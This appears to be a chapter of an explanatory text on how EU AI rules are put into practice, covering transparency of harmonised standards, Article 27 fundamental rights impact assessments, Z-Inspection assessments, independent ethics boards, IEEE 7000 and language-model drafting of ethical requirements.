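Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice made the complaint harder to dismiss. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

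The Commission thinks draft standards do not have to be published. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but they neither draft nor vote. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law. Its main protection against a bad standard is therefore to refuse to cite it.

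In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced this request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

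Her two conclusions are compatible, because the Commission can review a standard properly even if the public can't see who argued for which threshold. Openness matters more for these standards than for one that sets the dimensions of a plug, because some of the choices in them are about whose interests count, and technical expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to make those choices.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

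Article 27 of the Act covers how high-risk systems are used, which suppliers don't control. It requires some *deployers*, the organisations that use these systems, to assess how their use could affect people's rights. The High-Level Expert Group recommended a similar but voluntary assessment before completing ALTAI.

Public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risks in some kinds of insurance must do the assessment. This covers a public hospital that uses an AI tool to rank applicants for nursing jobs, but not an ordinary retailer that uses the same tool to hire shop staff, even though the retailer's rejected applicants may be just as badly affected.

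Before first using the tool, the hospital has to set out:

- the hiring process in which it will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific harms that those groups may suffer
- how people will oversee the tool
- what the hospital will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

A hospital that answers honestly has to mention that its recruiters read only the top five applications, which no test of the model would reveal. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the information if it thinks something has changed. But Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the hospital must stop using the tool. The hospital has to decide for itself how much harm is acceptable, as the supplier does under the risk management draft.

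On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. Its AI Office developed the questionnaire with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. The questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. To avoid duplicate work, they may refer to or reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

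The Spanish consumer federation CECU had criticised the duty a year earlier in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), objecting to its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. CECU called for active participation in the assessments and effective transparency about them. Although a template can make the questions clearer, it can't bring the retailer within the scope of Article 27.

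Deployers may also lack the knowledge to answer. The Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations developing, selling and using AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, and it asked for clear and consistent guidance. This makes a strong case for a common questionnaire. However, ALTAI was also a common questionnaire, and its assessors disagreed widely about the same recommender system.

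Guidance on weighing the answers exists for a related purpose, fundamental rights impact assessment. In May 2026 the law professor Alessandro Mantelero (2026) advised researchers on EU-funded projects about these assessments in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averages across rights. A hospital using it couldn't offset a serious risk of discrimination with a good rating for privacy. Two assessors could still disagree about whether the discrimination risk is serious.

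The AI Office is looking for deployers who will each try the draft template on one of their own systems. This trial can show which questions confuse people and how long the assessment takes. To find out whether the template makes assessments more consistent, the office would also need several teams to assess the same system independently.

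## Assessment by mixed teams and other proposed remedies

With a common template, every assessor gets the same questions but answers them alone. Z-Inspection, a voluntary method of assessing AI systems, has people from different professions examine a system together and agree on what is wrong with it. Other reformers would assign interpretation to an independent board, trace every requirement back to a value, use language models to write first drafts, record assessors' doubts, or rely on the character of developers.

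Any of these remedies might make assessors agree more, or might only show where they disagree. It also matters whether a remedy addresses effects beyond the software, and whether anyone has shown that it changed a system or prevented harm.

### How Z-Inspection works

The method began in 2019, when a group of university computer scientists tried to apply the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* to an actual system. They could examine the technology but did not know enough to judge its use or recognise many of the ethical problems, so they recruited people who did. The heart-monitor evaluation that Brusseau described was their first case. Roberto Zicari, who leads the initiative, counted 28 affiliated laboratories and 18 other institutions in December 2024.

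An assessment has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. During set-up, the participants establish who asked for the assessment and why, whether they will publish the results, and who has a conflict of interest. They also decide how much of the system's context to examine. If they assess the tool that ranks job applicants without looking at the job advertisement, they can't discover that its wording discouraged some people from applying.

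The developers recommend a team of 10 to 20 people. They found that larger teams lost time to communication, while smaller ones could miss whole areas of expertise. Their sample team has 15 members, here adapted to the ranking tool:

| Role | Number | For the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | Coordinates the work and the reports |
| Rapporteur | 1 | Takes minutes and organises the employer's documents |
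| Owners of the system | 2 | The manager who bought the tool and the person who runs it |
| Domain experts | 3 | Specialists in recruitment |
| Technical experts | 3 | Specialists in machine learning and data |
| Representative of the users | 1 | A recruiter who works with the shortlists |
| Ethicists | 2 | Help the others to recognise and describe ethical problems |
| Legal experts | 2 | Specialists in employment and data protection law |

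The sample team in this table includes no rejected applicants or other representatives of the people affected. The developers' longer list of roles does include such representatives, and patients have filled that role in some medical cases. The developers say they still need to experiment with whether and how to involve them.

In the assess phase, the owners present the system in a series of workshops. The team then writes socio-technical scenarios, which describe who uses the system, what they expect from it, and what happens around it. The owners have to support their claims with evidence. If the employer claims that recruiters look at every application whatever its score, the evidence might be a log of which applications they opened. The argument linking the two might be that opening an application for at least a minute counts as looking at it. According to Zicari, the team treats a claim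 without evidence as an assumption and lists it as a possible risk.

The team next splits into small groups by profession. Each group writes its own report before seeing the others', so that one person's first impression doesn't spread to everyone. The members describe problems, or "issues", in their own words, and only then map each issue to one or more of the seven key requirements. The developers also tried mapping to the four principles in the Guidelines, which were too coarse, and to the subdivisions of the seven requirements, which offered too many choices. A group of "mappers" drawn from all the professions then merges the lists and must agree on the result.

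In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations based on the kind of conflict it has found. For what Brusseau called a practical tension, it might recommend collecting more data. For a "true dilemma", which nothing can resolve, it advises the owners to be open about which value they are giving up. Other conflicts disappear once somebody finds a third option.

The dispute over equal true-positive rates and similar selection rates would probably count as a true dilemma. The employer would then have to choose between them and explain its choice. Z-Inspection would not settle which to choose, because its developers deliberately leave the choice between rival theories of justice outside the method.

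### Is variation a strength?

The developers report that the mapping depends strongly on the background of whoever does it. In their largest case, more than 40 experts assessed software that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients, and they raised over 50 issues. The mappers first tried to sort these by key requirement, but groups had filed similar issues under very different requirements. Doctors, ethicists and engineers had also described similar problems in different terms. The team then used language-processing software to find clusters of similar descriptions, and the mappers settled the final list by discussion.

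In that case, for example, the team found it difficult to link a lung image to the severity score the software gave it. This was a transparency problem, but the final mapping also placed it under human oversight and technical robustness. All three make sense, since a doctor who can't see where a score came from can't easily correct it or notice a malfunction.

The developers regard this variation as a strength because people with different backgrounds notice different sides of a problem. They are probably right when the goal is to find problems. If five experts work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing a particular harm, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Five people from the same profession would probably do worse, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

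The argument is weaker for the mapping of problems to requirements. If one group files a problem under transparency and another files one under robustness, both may have found the same problem. The difference matters little if the system's owners receive a recommendation about the problem itself, but it would mislead anyone who compared two systems by counting the issues under each requirement.

A team's consensus doesn't establish reliability, because the team has to produce a single list and a second team might agree just as firmly on a different one. The developers describe no comparison between two teams. They acknowledge that the mapping and merging are subjective and that a team can wrongly dismiss a problem because of its members' biases or gaps in knowledge.

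### What the assessments changed

Disagreement helped most clearly in an assessment of software for diagnosing skin cancer. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence had built a prototype that explains to dermatologists why an image classifier suspects a melanoma. According to *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, 35 experts discussed it in three online workshops and then in groups of three to five. They first clarified terms, for example by distinguishing an "early" from a "timely" diagnosis and overdiagnosis from underdiagnosis. Two well-founded expert opinions conflicted, and the discussion led the designers to revise the system's main aim.

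This was a good time to disagree, because the designers had not yet decided whether dermatologists or patients would use the software. The team believes it found problems that traditional engineering would have missed, but it had no comparison group. An ordinary check of the data could reveal one limitation, the absence of darker skin tones from the training images. No one had run a clinical trial, so it is unknown whether patients would benefit from the new aim.

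Z-Inspection teams look beyond the component to staff, institutions and whether a system suits its purpose, and the method's developers recommend continued monitoring after release. But the teams' scenarios are informed guesses about what people will do, and past teams lacked specialists in human behaviour and interface design. One team began assessing the Copenhagen software for recognising cardiac arrests after the randomised trial had ended, so that case can't show whether a workshop would have predicted how dispatchers responded to the alerts.

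There is some evidence that assessments led to changes in systems. The heart monitor gained a yellow result, and the skin-cancer software gained a new aim. In 2022, a team assessed an algorithm that the Dutch province of Fryslân used to map heathland from satellite images. The government IT group that took part called the results "of great importance for the entire Dutch government", but this is a participant's endorsement rather than a measurement. None of these reports compares harm before and after an assessment, and the developers say that getting owners to act on recommendations is an unsolved practical problem.

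### An independent ethics board

A Z-Inspection team interprets the requirements afresh for each system. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, propose that an independent board should do it for a whole institution. They developed the method for defence, but also have healthcare and the courts in mind. The board would work in three steps:

1. It divides the life of an AI system into stages and identifies the ethical risks of each stage and who is accountable for them.
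2. It interprets the institution's principles and writes requirements for each stage.
3. It decides which principle takes precedence when two of them conflict, depending on the purpose and context.

For the second step, Taddeo and colleagues borrow "teleological" interpretation from constitutional law, in which judges consider what a provision is meant to protect as well as its wording. As an example, they apply this method to the British Ministry of Defence's principle of human-centricity. Before a project could move from procurement to design, it would need an analysis of its ethical risks, proof that its military value justified any harm to rights, a comparison showing that it was more sustainable than the alternatives, and evidence that the supplier shared information openly.

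The third step lets the board be stricter where more is at stake. If a supplier can't explain how its system reached a result, nobody may be able to determine who was responsible for an error. The board might tolerate some of this risk in software that manages supplies but almost none in a weapon.

The board would include experts in AI, ethics, law and defence, together with representatives of the armed forces, technology companies, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross. Taddeo and colleagues want the board to be independent mainly because developers may choose whichever interpretation of a principle suits them, and because institutions may leave difficult ethical decisions to employees who lack the time or knowledge to make them.

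A board could reduce variation within an institution, since every project would work to the same requirements, but two boards might still interpret the same principle differently. The method also relies on members considering one another's interests until they find rules they can all accept as fair. An arms supplier and the Red Cross may never find such rules, and Taddeo and colleagues include no procedure for a board that can't agree.

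The board would examine a system's purpose and use from procurement to retirement, so its requirements would cover effects beyond the software. But there is no evidence yet that the method works. Taddeo and colleagues call their example requirements "purely hypothetical" and report no board that has used the method. They also say the method is not enough without training, enforcement and an institution that takes ethics seriously.

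### Engineering from values

IEEE, a professional association for engineers, published the IEEE 7000 standard in 2021. Under its process, known as value-based engineering, a project team asks stakeholders which values are at stake, turns these into "ethical value requirements", and derives the system's technical requirements from them. The team records each link so that, as with the values hierarchy, someone who objects to the result can point to the step that went wrong.

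This record makes differences visible, but two teams can still start with different values, as the trainees did when they examined the smart teddy bear. Consulting stakeholders can help a team assess effects beyond the software, but only if it consults the people who experience them.

*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, by Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, identifies several weaknesses in value-sensitive design, an older, related approach. The approach is good at discovering what people value but has no concrete way to turn those values into system properties. It also concentrates on the design stage, although people's values may change after release. One of its techniques for handling conflicts adds up stakeholders' responses without accounting for who has more power or more to lose. If 30 recruiters liked automatic video interviews and five applicants with speech impairments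 objected, a simple count would favour the recruiters. IEEE 7000 addresses the first weakness by linking values to technical requirements, but it doesn't establish whose values should prevail through those links.

Software teams may also find the standard awkward to use. In *The Ethical Requirements Stack*, Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson (2026) point out that its phases run in sequence, whereas many teams work in short cycles and revise their requirements as they go. They propose a stack of four layers that a team can revise at any time. For a fitness app, the top layer might require compliance with data protection law. The second layer would be the user's right to withdraw consent, the third a screen for managing permissions, and the fourth a function for viewing, changing or deleting data.

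The stack was tested in two workshops of about three hours each, and nobody went on to build the app. The exercise therefore shows that people can arrange requirements in this way, but not that users would be better protected.

### Drafts by language models

Agbese and colleagues also used the workshops to compare people with a language model. Ten researchers wrote 249 requirements for the fitness app, and ChatGPT wrote 620. The researchers concentrated on broad aims, while ChatGPT produced more specific tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ChatGPT often worked from the researchers' short descriptions of users' needs.

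ChatGPT covered more themes than the researchers, but neither covered much about who the app's stakeholders were. A reviewer who relies on ChatGPT to fill gaps may therefore miss those that it and the researchers have in common. Checking ChatGPT's list would also take a person almost 21 hours at two minutes per requirement.

Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, assigned the work to four copies of a language model with different instructions. One drafted requirements, another checked their quality, the third looked for ethical problems, and the last wrote up the result. For comparison, they gave the same model a single prompt. They measured both against requirements from short interviews, each with one researcher who had worked on the system:

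| System | Requirements from the interview | Found by the four agents | Found with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of fake reviews in Arabic | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Translator for Saudi Sign Language | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Both | 21 | 14 | 14 |

Yamani and colleagues report overall success rates of 81% for the agents and 75% for the single prompt. Those percentages count drafted requirements separately even when several match the same interview requirement. If each interview requirement counts once, both methods score 14 of 21.

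The agents added useful material, including 12 relevant requirements for the sign-language app that neither the interview nor the single prompt had produced. But both methods missed the rule that everyone who contributes data must sign a consent form. Yamani and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and current models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model would find today. The interviews lasted only 30 to 40 minutes and probably missed some requirements too.

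A shared draft could reduce variation by giving every reviewer the same starting point, but it could also make reviewers agree too easily, as may have happened with TERE4AI's experts. Drafts can also vary. With a single prompt, the model once generated a recommendation that the training videos include women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but it did not do so consistently when Yamani and colleagues repeated the prompt.

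Some of the drafted requirements concerned the organisation, such as answering appeals within 72 hours and preparing for incidents. However, a model given only a short description of a ranking tool can't account for the fact that recruiters stop reading after the fifth application. Neither study tracked its requirements through to a finished system. Yamani and colleagues warn that companies could use automated drafting to look ethical without consulting anyone, and they regard human review as only a partial safeguard.

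### Recording doubts and reasons

After their four assessments of one recommender differed so much, Tokas and colleagues suggested a much simpler change. Assessors should record how confident they are in each answer, along with their reasons and assumptions, and the tool should carry that uncertainty through to its recommendations. It should also show which answers led to each recommendation, which ALTAI's online version does not.

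With such a record, the organisation could see which low scores came from missing documents, obtain those documents and ask the assessor to look again. That might bring the scores closer together, but it would only make differences in values more visible.

Recording reasons does not by itself widen what an assessment covers. Tokas and colleagues also recommend mapping the customer's journey, from searching for a product to receiving it, to see where the AI affects people. They used such a map to decide what to assess, but have not tested the record of doubts. Assessors in the AIReg-Bench study could flag difficult judgements but seldom did, so assessors may not use a box for uncertainty either. The platform's employees considered ALTAI thorough but "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, and they might not find a longer form more useful.

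### Character in place of detailed rules

In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) argues that AI ethics should concentrate on the people who build the systems, not on more detailed requirements. He derives the four basic virtues of justice, honesty, responsibility and care from the usual principles. An honest developer, for example, will be inclined to disclose a fault even if no rule requires it. Two further virtues help people act on these four. Prudence helps them notice their own biases, and fortitude helps them resist pressure from colleagues and managers.

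Hagendorff argues that principles alone have little influence on conduct. He cites an experiment in which software developers and students judged ethical scenarios, and those who had seen a professional code of ethics answered much like those who had not. Rewards and penalties can even make conduct worse, because people who face a fine may treat it as the price of misconduct. He therefore recommends good examples from managers, less time pressure, regular discussion of ethical problems and openness to outside criticism. He also recommends employing more women, who in many studies tolerate unethical conduct less than men do.

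The experiment is weaker evidence against requirements than against codes, because reading a code is very different from having to pass a check before releasing a product.

Good character also wouldn't settle disputes between assessors, since the two experts who disagree about the shortlist may both be just, honest and careful. Hagendorff answers the objection that any list of virtues is arbitrary by saying that every ethical theory has arbitrary foundations. But it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company met a requirement than whether its engineers are caring.

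Virtues may help more with effects beyond the component. A conscientious engineer can notice a harm that no requirement covers and speak up about it. But she may lose her job or visa for doing so, so fortitude is a lot to ask of her unless the organisation protects her. Hagendorff bases his case on psychology and research into business ethics, and does not test his programme on an AI team. He recommends outside audits and public participation in case virtue fails, so his proposal complements assessment more than it replaces it.

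### Who pays, and who chooses the experts

Members of Z-Inspection teams work unpaid, or as part of their research, and take no money from the system's owner. This protects their independence but limits what they can do. Contributions have been uneven, and the teams could not find enough qualified people to review code or test security. Five assessments each took between five and 20 months. If 15 people spent 40 hours each on the ranking tool, the employer would receive 600 hours of expert work for free. Volunteers can't do that much work for every employer, or repeat it whenever a supplier updates its software.

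Paid assessors could do more, but an owner who pays them can choose lenient ones. An independent board has the same problem. Taddeo and colleagues set out who should sit on theirs, but not who would appoint or pay the members. British defence funds supported their research, and Taddeo sits on the Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory board. This shows how closely experts in a specialised field may be connected to the institution they would have to judge, though it doesn't discredit the proposal.

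Even an unpaid team depends on the system's owner, who requests the assessment, supplies the information and decides what to do with the recommendations. Z-Inspection's developers noticed that owners tended to control the account of how a system would be used, which is one reason they insist on evidence. When an outside company had built the system, the developers kept that company off the team because of its conflict of interest, and sometimes communicated with it only through the owner. This protects the team's judgement but can make technical information harder to get.

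The choice of experts also influences what an assessment finds. Z-Inspection selects people mainly for their skills, and its developers acknowledge that this choice is itself an ethical matter. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* presents a toolkit that treats ethical expertise as something many people hold in part, including members of marginalised groups. The toolkit gives companies instructions for involving these people from the start and asks companies to justify building an AI system at all. It also warns of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people without giving them any real influence. For example, an employer could invite a rejected applicant to workshops on its ranking tool but ignore what she says.
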